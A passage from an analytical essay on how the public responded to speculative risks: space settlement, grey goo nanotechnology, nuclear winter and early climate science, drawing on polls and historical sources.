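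Plans for settlement have advanced anyway, backed by people who did not need the public to care. McCray traces a line from L5 members who started small rocket companies in the 1980s to *SpaceShipOne*, which made the first privately funded human spaceflight in 2004 with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk have backed settlement with larger fortunes. Bezos, who studied at Princeton while O'Neill taught there, presented O'Neill's cylinders in 2019 as the long-term aim of his company Blue Origin. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the goal of settling Mars. In February 2026 he announced that the company had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which he thought it could build in under ten years.

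Governments have their own reasons to build on the Moon, including rivalry with other countries. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a return to the Moon by 2028 and a permanent outpost after that. The columnist Lintaro Donovan welcomed the order as a way to get there before America's adversaries. AllMind's *The Artemis Moon base project is legally dubious*, a summary of a news article, says NASA is aiming for a base by about 2030 and describes a competing Chinese programme with Russia. The rivalry is serious enough that Borowitz, Hines and Rubin (2025), in *The United States Should Act Now to Mitigate Conflict Escalation*, called for steps to prevent a conflict on the Moon.

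Borowitz and Muir-Harmony (2023) point out that human spaceflight takes a large share of the American civil space budget despite only moderate public support. Competition with China helps explain how politicians can defend this spending. In Pew's 2023 survey, 69 percent of Americans thought it essential for their country to remain a world leader in space. A president can therefore present a Moon base as a way to stay ahead, even though few voters have asked for one.

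## Nanotechnology: the grey goo scare that faded

Cryonics and space colonies posed no threat to people who ignored them, but grey goo would have killed everyone. The idea came from Eric Drexler, O'Neill's former research assistant. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) predicted molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything from common materials. He also warned that if such machines could copy themselves, they might escape and consume the living world, leaving behind what came to be nicknamed "grey goo". The idea received much publicity in the early 2000s, but surveys suggest that few people ever worried about it.

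### How the machines would multiply

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed a "molecular assembler", whose robotic arm, about a hundred atoms long, would hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right place until it bonded. A tape would carry the instructions, and conveyors would bring fuel and raw materials. Living cells do something similar when their ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions. An assembler that carried the instructions for building itself could make a copy, which could then make more copies.

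Drexler supposed that such a replicator contained a billion atoms and could put a million of them in place every second. It would then need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. If every copy starts copying too, the number after t seconds is

number of replicators = 2^(t / 1,000)

If the population doubled every 1,000 seconds, one replicator would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. If only the original machine made copies, it would produce 36 in that time. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the doubling population would weigh more than a tonne after 66 doublings, or about 18 hours, and more than the Earth after 138 doublings, or about 38 hours.

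Drexler pointed out that the raw materials would run out long before then. But replicators that escaped from a laboratory might use plants and animals as raw material, and he thought they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who also believed that assemblers were possible, worked out what would slow them down. Ordinary rock contains little carbon or usable energy, so replicators made mostly of carbon would have to feed on living things. He estimated that a basic replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds. Turning all the carbon in the biosphere into machines would take about 109 doublings, or three hours at that speed.

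Physical limits would make the process much slower than this. Machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about 23 days to reach the other side of the world, although releasing them in many places at once could shorten that. A shortage of sulphur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. The tightest limit in Freitas's analysis was waste heat. Breaking down and rebuilding so much matter would warm the planet, and replicators that worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

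Twenty months is still very little time to save the biosphere, and Freitas's reassurance depends on somebody watching for the machines and having a defence ready. He argued more convincingly that such machines were highly unlikely to appear by accident, because one that could digest every kind of living matter would be very hard to design. That left the risk of deliberate misuse, whereas grey goo had become famous as a laboratory accident.

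### From *Wired* to the Royal Society

The warning reached a much larger audience in the spring of 2000, when *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology shared a danger that nuclear weapons lacked: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. He changed his mind after a physicist told him in 1999 that electronic components made of single molecules were now practical. Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen in that time.

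Joy's essay drew attention largely because he was hard to dismiss as a crank or an enemy of technology. Markoff (2000) reported the essay as news and called him "an unlikely prophet". Two years later the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and attack people. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, science fiction writers took up an idea that Drexler had meant as a theoretical extreme, and many people thought it unfair that the idea became attached to nanotechnology as a whole.

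In Britain the fear reached the government. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that also opposed genetically modified crops, called in January 2003 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It mainly worried that companies were selling tiny particles that nobody had tested for safety. In April, newspapers reported that Prince Charles had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to discuss the risks of nanotechnology, and headlines linked him to grey goo. He wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe robots would devour the planet.

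The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned an independent study in June 2003. One member of its working group complained in Physics World that hardly a week went by without another scare story. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the study, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004. It left self-copying machines to an annex and called for public debate, urgent research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and rules to limit people's exposure to them. (Nanoparticles are specks less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and some sunscreens contain them.) In ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004), the campaigners called the study "a good start", and Britain's Trades Union Congress asked for strong rules to protect workers.

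### What the surveys found

The working group also paid for a poll. In early 2004, less than a year after the stories about Prince Charles, the research firm BMRB interviewed about 1,000 people in Great Britain. Of these, 29 percent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer some definition of it. Among those who could define it, 68 percent expected it to improve life and 4 percent expected it to make things worse.

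An American survey from the same year asked about self-copying machines directly. Researchers at North Carolina State University polled more than 1,500 people by telephone, and 80 percent said they were not worried about nanotechnology, as The Washington Times (2004) reported. The interviewers also read out five risks and asked which was the most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology*, a summary from the organisation that Drexler co-founded, gives the answers:

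| Risk | Chose it as the most important to avoid |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the human body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrolled spread of self-copying robots | 12% |

The 12 percent could overstate or understate how many people were worried. Respondents had to pick one of the five, so some may have had no real fear of any of them, and others may have feared the robots but feared surveillance more. Since 80 percent were not worried about nanotechnology at all, no more than about a fifth of Americans were worried about grey goo, unless many of the 80 percent would have changed their answer when an interviewer mentioned it.

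The longest series of polls came from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington that hired the polling firm Hart Research. In August 2006 Hart asked 1,014 American adults how much they had heard about nanotechnology. Ten percent said a lot, 20 percent said some and 42 percent said nothing. Seven percent thought the risks would outweigh the benefits. The Wilson Center's press release, *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*, mistakenly reported this figure as 35 percent because, as Hart later explained, two rows had been swapped.

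Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) contains the correction and reports a second poll of 1,014 adults. This time 6 percent had heard a lot about nanotechnology, and again 42 percent had heard nothing. Interviewers asked for an opinion on its risks and benefits, then read out a short description and asked again.

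| View of nanotechnology, 2007 | Before the description | After the description |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits will outweigh risks | 18% | 30% |
| Risks will outweigh benefits | 6% | 22% |
| About equal | 25% | 37% |
| Not sure | 51% | 11% |

Half the public had no opinion of nanotechnology until an interviewer described it to them. Among people who had never heard of it, the share who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits rose from 4 to 31 percent after the description. This shows how easily a pollster can prompt concern about something people had not thought about before. The description mentioned harm from breathing in nanomaterials, damage to the environment and invisible spying devices, but not self-copying machines, so the 22 percent does not measure concern about grey goo.

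Publicity and consumer products did little to raise public awareness of nanotechnology. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Awareness of and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2008) reported that almost half of American adults had heard nothing about it. In Hart's 2009 poll of 1,001 adults, 30 percent had heard a lot or some, the same as in 2006. IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle* describes a Harris poll from about three years later in which only 5 percent had heard a lot.

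### Why the fear did not spread

Drexler had a reputation among scientists as a salesman for technology he could not yet build. A reporter for MIT Technology Review heard him tell an audience that nobody had given him a technical criticism that stood up. Nobody in the audience challenged him, but one researcher said afterwards, "I don't believe in anyone's utopia."

His most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 Smalley published two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American*. The first was that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom might bond to one and not come off.

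Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated this. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would hold one another in place. Smalley responded that known enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, silicon or most of the other materials modern technology needs. Drexler answered that he had meant a mechanical factory with conveyor belts and no enzymes. He argued that holding the molecules in the right position would make the right reaction happen and prevent most of the wrong ones. Smalley thought this was naive, because a robot arm that pushed two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but seldom the one the designer wanted.

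Smalley's argument about fingers was weak against a design that did not use them. His later point was stronger, because Drexler could cite calculations but no working device, and few, if any, reactions had been shown to work this way. Other critics worried about Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by surrounding molecules. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) accepted that Drexler knew about the problem and hoped to design around it with very stiff materials. These objections did not prove that assemblers were impossible, but journalists and officials could now quote Smalley, a Nobel laureate, against the idea.

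Smalley also had a practical motive. According to Baum, he believed talk about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The US government had launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in late 2003 Congress passed an act that would raise yearly federal spending on the field above $1 billion by 2008. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's name for building with assemblers, was feasible. Late in the process, someone changed the term to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already do. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to get the study removed.

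Drexler's ideas had helped win support for the initiative. During the House debate, one congressman looked forward to "an age of self-replication". But the money went to chemistry and materials science, and Open Philanthropy notes that the initiative largely excluded Drexler. The word "nanotechnology" came to cover the funded research too. Drexler had used it for assemblers in the 1980s, but by 2003 he had given it up because it covered so many other things. The public encountered nanotechnology in products such as stain-resistant trousers, sunscreen and better golf clubs.

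Drexler then withdrew much of the warning. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves. Desktop-sized factories could do the work, and these would be no more able to get out of control than other factory equipment. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler had concentrated on self-copying because he first modelled his machines on living cells. The journal's publisher announced the paper under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), although Drexler and Phoenix still held that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators.

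Even before the paper, Drexler was an unusual person to lead a campaign against nanotechnology's dangers, because he wanted the technology. In his letters to Smalley, he argued that its potential for abuse made research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that falling behind would amount to unilateral disarmament. Anyone who accepted his whole argument would therefore have had reason to support more nanotechnology.

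These setbacks came too late to explain why the fear had spread so little. The British poll took place only weeks after the letters appeared and months before the 2004 paper, and by then most people had not heard of nanotechnology. A better explanation is that no laboratory had an assembler, so there could be no accident, victim or prototype to photograph. Unlike with AIDS, journalists had little new to report after *Prey*.

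Scientists could test nanoparticles, unlike grey goo, and regulators could act on the results. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Physics Today that dumping fullerenes in a river would probably kill a lot of fish, and that her group had found a simple way to make the fullerenes harmless.

### The fear of another fight over modified food

Officials may also have stopped a wider alarm from developing. European shoppers had turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, after it was already on sale, and nanotechnology's funders did not want to repeat the experience. NISE Net's *Public Perception* describes serious concern in government and industry that stories about self-copying machines could destroy public support. In Britain the favoured remedy was "upstream" engagement, which meant involving the public before products arrived and opinions hardened. For *Moving engagement "upstream"?*,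 Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) interviewed 24 stakeholders to assess what the 2004 study had contributed to this approach. The American act of 2003 also provided for studies of ethical and social questions.

The officials' worry was reasonable. In Hart's 2007 poll, only 7 percent of respondents were ready to buy food enhanced with nanotechnology, while 29 percent said they would not buy it and 62 percent wanted more information first. A food scandal might have turned this caution into a boycott, and early research and regulation may have made such a scandal less likely.

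Early action does not explain the lack of fear about grey goo. The American survey in which only 12 percent picked self-copying robots came out shortly before the British study. Toumey (2004), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, found so little public reaction in the United States that he turned to earlier technologies, including genetically modified food, to guess what it might be like. Officials had hardly any public alarm to calm, and were responding to press coverage and their own memory of the last controversy. People who followed the subject closely could easily mistake this attention for public feeling. In 2004, The New Atlantis claimed that very few technologies had ever been so feared in advance, but four in five Americans told pollsters that year that they were not worried.

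### Grey goo and nanoparticles on the four levels

Surveys of "nanotechnology" mix the two dangers together, and the evidence for each is thinner than the number of polls suggests.

| Level | Grey goo | Nanoparticles |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No poll asked about it by name; probably low, since about four in ten Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology | Also not measured separately, and probably low |
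| Prompted concern | 12% of Americans chose it as the most important of five risks in 2004 | 19% chose it in the same survey, and many people were wary of nanotechnology in food |
| Salience | No sign of any | No sign of any |
| Political pressure | Very little, though press coverage helped to prompt an official inquiry | Some, from campaigners and trade unions who wanted limits on production or exposure |

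Press attention to grey goo peaked around 2003 and 2004, about 17 years after *Engines of Creation*. According to Physics Today, grey goo got more coverage in the popular press than any other worry about nanotechnology. But the British working group recommended that the government study and regulate nanoparticles instead.

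## Nuclear winter: public attention within two years, then forgetting

Unlike the machines that could have caused grey goo, the weapons that could cause a nuclear winter already existed, and in the early 1980s most Americans were afraid of them. A nuclear winter could ruin harvests even in countries that no bomb had hit. The idea went from a scientific journal to prime-time television in less than two years, but a 2023 poll suggests that few people now know much about it.

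### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area, first with its flash of heat and then by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. The effect on the climate depends mostly on how high the soot goes. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, explains that soot low in the atmosphere settles or washes out in days or weeks. Soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warms the air around them and lifts them higher, while the shaded ground below gets colder. Land cools faster than the oceans, rainfall changes within about two weeks, and crops fail.

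The scientists who named nuclear winter estimated the smoke by multiplying four quantities:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke

Disagreements about these quantities compound. A critic who halves all four gets one-sixteenth of the smoke. The effect on sunlight can be steeper still, because light fades exponentially as it passes through a cloud. Leaving aside scattered light,

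share of sunlight reaching the ground = e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. If τ is 3, about 5 percent of the light gets through, which is too little for most plants to live on. With a tenth of the smoke, τ is 0.3 and 74 percent gets through. Some critics thought the original estimate of smoke was ten times too high, which would have turned a catastrophe into a dull summer.

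### From smoke to "nuclear winter"

Scientists had considered the danger long before the 1980s. Spencer Weart traces its history in *Wintry Doom* (2022), part of the American Institute of Physics' online history of global warming. In an unpublicised 1956 study, the Weather Bureau said that dust from a nuclear war could conceivably start an ice age, and a review published in 1958 made a milder version of the point. A few scientists tried to publicise the threat in the 1960s, but the public scarcely noticed. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke to those of a large volcanic eruption. They might cool the planet by a degree or so, which seemed minor compared with the war's other horrors.

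Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist who had been collecting smoke from burning forests in Brazil, thought the panel had neglected fires. In 1982 he and the American chemist John Birks published "The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon". They calculated that smoke from burning cities, forests and oilfields would keep at least half of midday sunlight, and possibly more than 99 percent, from reaching the ground for weeks, and concluded that many survivors would probably starve.

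Another group had come to the subject by studying Mars. When the Mariner 9 probe arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, warming its upper air and chilling its surface. Carl Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon applied what they learned to volcanic dust on Earth, and their calculations agreed with measurements taken after eruptions. They then joined Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman to study nuclear war, and Crutzen and Birks alerted them to the importance of smoke. *Science* published the five scientists' paper in December 1983. It is known as TTAPS, after their initials. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter".

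Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. In *Nuclear Winter*, his article for the general public, Sagan (1983) wrote that sunlight would fall to a few percent of normal. Temperatures inland would drop to −25°C and stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Even a war of only 100 megatons, all of it over cities, would be almost as bad.

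The smoke equation helps explain that result. Howard Maccabee, a physician who criticised the theory in *Nuclear Winter*, a 1985 article in Reason, noted that the smaller war had one-fiftieth of the explosive power but about half as many explosions over cities. The nuclear winter paper had also assumed twice as much fuel to burn in the smaller war. The result depended much more on how much city burned than on the total size of the bombs.

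### A planned launch

Sagan published an article on the results in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. He invited readers to write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In April, the organisers of a planned conference had hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli, whose chairman later put the cost of the campaign at $100,000. Scientists reviewed the results at a meeting that month, and Sagan wrote that more than 100 had scrutinised them in all.

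The next day about 500 scientists, officials and campaigners met in Washington, with a hundred media representatives present and a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. The firm's chairman thought the American invasion of Grenada had also helped attract coverage, because restrictions on reporting it left journalists short of news.

Estimates of how many people saw the article differ widely. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a study of the publicity and polling of 1983, says *Parade* had 80 million readers. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* says more than 10 million Americans received the magazine. Both figures could be right, since several people may read one copy. But 80 million was about a third of the American population, and many of the magazine's readers would have skipped the article. It is safer to say that the article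 reached at least 10 million people, whether or not they read it.

The largest audience came from a film outside the campaign, *The Day After*, an ABC television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November. The film did not mention nuclear winter, but ABC followed it with a panel discussion in which Sagan told viewers that the reality would be much worse. Newspapers ran stories making the same point.

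Television news gave nuclear winter less attention. Powell cites a 1989 study by David Rubin and Constance Cummings, which found that network journalists accepted the idea uncritically and then largely ignored it. The journalists already believed that life would not survive a nuclear war, so they saw little news value in further evidence.

Nuclear winter reached the public less than two years after Crutzen and Birks's paper on smoke, but about 25 years after the first published warning about dust.

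### A fear that was already there

The campaign against nuclear weapons began before the theory and was much larger than anything the theory produced. It mainly demanded a "freeze", under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated for it in New York. By the autumn of 1983 the movement was past its peak and had just lost a vote in the Senate.

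Powell collected national polls from before and after the launch. None included a question about nuclear winter, so they can only show whether fear of nuclear war changed.

| Question | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Worried "a lot" about nuclear war | 51% in June 1983, 59% in September 1983 | 60% in December 1983 |
| Would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war | 53% in March 1982 | 63% in November 1985 |
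| Thought nuclear war likely or inevitable | 40% on average in 1982 | 12.5% in 1986, from a single survey |

Worry rose by eight points over the summer of 1983, probably because a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. It then rose by one point, well within sampling error, over the period that included Sagan's article, the conference and the film. Powell suggests that the public was already saturated with fear, but that can only be part of the explanation, since about four in ten people were not yet worried "a lot".

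The share of people who thought war likely fell, but this is weak evidence against the campaign's influence. Sagan was warning about how bad a war would be, and he hoped the warning would make one less likely. The 1986 figure also averages two questions, one of them about war with China. The question about survival is a better test, and Sagan might have hoped for its ten-point rise. But the rise took more than three years, *The Day After* could have caused it just as easily, and most people already preferred death in 1982. *Public mood*, a survey analysis published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984, also found that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange.

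Public concern about nuclear war may have risen for a while. In early December 1983, 18 percent of Americans named an issue related to nuclear war as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year. The film and the collapse of arms talks in November are at least as likely as nuclear winter to have caused the increase. Even then, 52 percent named the economy. Nuclear war came close to the economy only in 1985, when economic worries were low.

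Nuclear winter therefore seems to have drawn on an existing fear of nuclear war without adding much to it. The idea spread quickly because Sagan did not have to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons existed, that governments might use them or that the result would be terrible, and because a movement was already looking for new arguments. For the same reason, public interest in the theory depended on people continuing to fear nuclear war.

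Ordinary people could do little about the theory except write letters. In surveys of high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman found that students who often worried about nuclear war were more inclined to take part in politics, while those who expected humanity to be destroyed were less inclined. Sagan wanted people to worry, but his descriptions of frozen crops and unburied bodies could easily have encouraged them to expect destruction.

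### Winter or autumn

Sagan's group had used a very simple model, which calculated how temperature varied with height but not from place to place. In the model, smoke covered the Northern Hemisphere evenly from the start. Maccabee objected that real smoke would be patchy, and that even a few gaps would let in much more light. He added that heat from the oceans would limit the cold and rain would remove much of the soot. He also doubted that the soot would reach the stratosphere, because smoke from the firestorms in Hamburg and Dresden during the Second World War had risen no higher than 10 kilometres.

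Some of Maccabee's other objections were weaker. He pointed out that the 1815 eruption of Tambora put a similar weight of particles into the stratosphere and cooled the hemisphere by less than a degree. But soot absorbs far more sunlight than most volcanic particles, so equal weights should not have equal effects. Maccabee had also led a group that promoted civil defence, and he disliked Sagan's conclusion that shelters were useless. The model's simplifications did not all favour Sagan's case. Sagan thought his group might have badly underestimated how long the cold would last, because warm air above cold air keeps the atmosphere from mixing.

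Better models soon produced milder predictions. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that a nuclear war would cause something more like a "nuclear fall", with effects that varied by latitude. It would probably not kill everyone, but it could still cause major crop failures, especially if the war happened in spring. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes large studies from the same decade that also lowered the most extreme estimates of cooling but still predicted a catastrophe.

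In 1991 Sagan used the theory to warn that if Iraqi forces set Kuwait's oil wells alight, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in southern Asia. Iraqi forces burned more than 600 wells, but most of the smoke stayed low and only the region cooled. The failed prediction hurt Sagan's credibility. The fires were only a partial test of nuclear winter, because scattered oil wells do not produce the single enormous column of heat that a burning city might.

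Research revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists modelled a war between India and Pakistan and predicted harmful global cooling, though not quite a nuclear winter. They also found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their smaller modern arsenals, could cool the Earth as much as the last ice age had. According to AIP's history, the newer models predict that a full-scale war would bring years of frozen summers and kill perhaps half of humanity. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, June 2026) reported modelling by Zhihong Zhuo's team in which a war between India and Pakistan damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

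Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, disagreed. In 2018 they calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global winter, because too little soot would rise high enough. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) cites contrary evidence from the 2017 Canadian wildfires. Their smoke rose to 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. The wildfires show that soot can rise this way, but not how much soot a modern city would produce.

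Ross observes that university and civilian government scientists usually predict severe cooling, while weapons scientists usually doubt it. He suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their interests, since a first strike makes little sense if the resulting cooling would starve the attacker. Sagan's group could be suspected of bias too, because it published with the stated aim of promoting arms control, but neither side's motives can settle how high soot rises.

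The National Academies committee ran no models and did not choose between the two sides. According to Ross, it found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagreement about whether that much would get there. The committee thought the fires and their smoke were especially uncertain, because nobody knows how well modern cities burn, particularly after a blast has reduced them to rubble. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist now, and recommended that scientists run their models on the same scenarios and compare results. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the emphasis at the launch was more on the range of possible outcomes than on extreme cases.

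Toon still works on the subject and gave a lecture at Stanford in October 2026. The lecture's abstract, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says environmental and social collapse could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but that these deaths are difficult to predict. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and arms control

Ingram writes of "strong evidence" that nuclear winter affected both Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but the evidence for its effect on Reagan is weak. He watched *The Day After* at Camp David and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", but Powell dates the entry to 10 October 1983, almost three weeks before Sagan's article appeared. The film also left out nuclear winter, so his reaction to it is not evidence that the theory influenced him.

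There is more evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev. In 1988 he told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Smithsonian magazine, and in a 2000 interview he said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a stimulus to act. But he made both remarks after the decisions they were meant to explain, and he had diplomatic reasons to praise an American scientist. There is little evidence from the time. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* reproduces an American intelligence assessment from December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power. Its analysts knew what Soviet leaders said publicly about nuclear winter but not what they believed.

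The arms agreements do not look like a response to the theory. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals cut to fewer than 1,000 warheads because he thought a nuclear winter was very unlikely below that level. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 abolished one class of missiles and left tens of thousands of warheads in place.

American officials took notice. Sagan debated the physicist Edward Teller before Congress in 1984, and two House subcommittees held a joint hearing in March 1985. That same month the Defense Department accepted that a nuclear winter might happen, but saw no reason to change its policy. People on both sides could use the theory to support policies they already wanted. Sagan used it to argue for disarmament, while Maccabee thought it strengthened the case for more accurate weapons, fallout shelters and Reagan's proposed missile defences. According to AIP's history,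 the warnings probably influenced only some policymakers. Most people already thought nuclear war too horrible to consider, and those who thought it winnable scoffed at the science.

Nuclear winter's clearest effect on a treaty came decades later. According to Ross, the prospect of climate disruption was an important reason supporters backed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

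### What people knew in 2023

The chance of a large nuclear war fell when the Cold War ended, and many scientists and policymakers turned to other subjects for nearly two decades. Experts have since returned to nuclear winter, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a June 2026 workshop in Stockholm. But public debate remains far smaller than it was in the 1980s. A sceptical commentary from the Independent Institute suggests that people under fifty have probably never heard of nuclear winter, and treats the topic as an example of Downs's attention cycle.

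The best evidence on this comes from an online survey by Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In January 2023 he surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States, and asked 750 in each country about nuclear winter.

| Source of knowledge about nuclear winter | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recent media or culture | 3.2% | 7.5% |
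| Recent academic studies | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Beliefs from the 1980s | 5.4% | 9.1% |

ScienceAlert reported the first row as the share who "had heard" about the consequences of nuclear war from contemporary media or culture, but Ingram's report describes these people as claiming a good understanding. Respondents had answered on a sliding scale from "never heard of it" to "know a lot". CSER's press release, *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' is too low given current risks* (2023), also blurred the distinction between having heard of nuclear winter and understanding it. The poll shows that few people think they know much about it, but far more may have heard of it. In both countries, more people claimed to know about it from the 1980s than from anything recent.

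Ingram also tested whether information would change what people wanted their governments to do. After answering the questions about nuclear winter, 1,500 people looked at two infographics for a minute. One was based on a 2022 study estimating that five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The other 1,500 people saw no infographics. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three small nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said how strongly they would support various responses.

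| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Saw the infographics | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 158 of 750 (21.1%) |
| United Kingdom | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 157 of 750 (20.9%) |

Ingram reported that support was 16 percent lower in the United States and 13 percent lower in Britain. Those are relative differences, equivalent to gaps of about three or four percentage points. He described his findings as statistically significant at the 95 percent level, but neither country's result reaches that level on a standard test. If the infographics had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8 times in 100 in the American sample and 15 times in 100 in the British one. For the two countries combined, the figure is about 2 in 100, so the infographics probably had a small effect.

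The drops were larger among American Democrats (36 percent) and British Conservatives (33 percent), whose parties were then in government. But these groups were smaller, and anyone who compares enough groups will usually find a striking result in one of them.

The cause of the effect is also unclear. The infographics gave deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, so people may have reacted simply to the number of dead. The informed group had also just answered a question about how most victims of a nuclear war would die, which alone might have made them more cautious. Ingram asked everyone how much the risk of global famine had affected their answers, but his report does not give the results.

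## Climate change: ninety years from first calculation to public issue

Global warming took 92 years to get from the first calculation to lasting public attention, far longer than nuclear winter. For much of that time, few scientists believed it would happen, and those who did looked forward to it.

### What scientists had to settle first

Sunlight passes through the air fairly easily and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb some of this radiation and send part of it back down. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the ice ages, calculated how much carbon dioxide affects temperature. He found that halving the gas would cool Europe by 4 to 5°C and doubling it would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. At the 1896 rate, burning coal would take about 3,000 years to double it, according to the American Institute of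 Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2024). Arrhenius did not think of this warming as a danger. *The Public and Climate* (Weart, 2018) quotes his hope that later generations would enjoy "more equable and better climates".

Other scientists soon decided Arrhenius was wrong. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported an experiment in which his assistant sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. Removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation got through. Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide in the air already blocked all the radiation it could, so adding more would make almost no difference. His mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab. The Earth loses its heat to space from the thin upper layers of the air. Extra carbon dioxide there makes heat escape from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less, so the planet warms until it again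 loses as much heat as it receives. Arrhenius made part of this argument in reply, but few people noticed, and in 1951 a standard American reference work on meteorology still described his theory as abandoned.

Most scientists also assumed that the oceans, which contain about fifty times as much carbon as the air, would absorb whatever people added.

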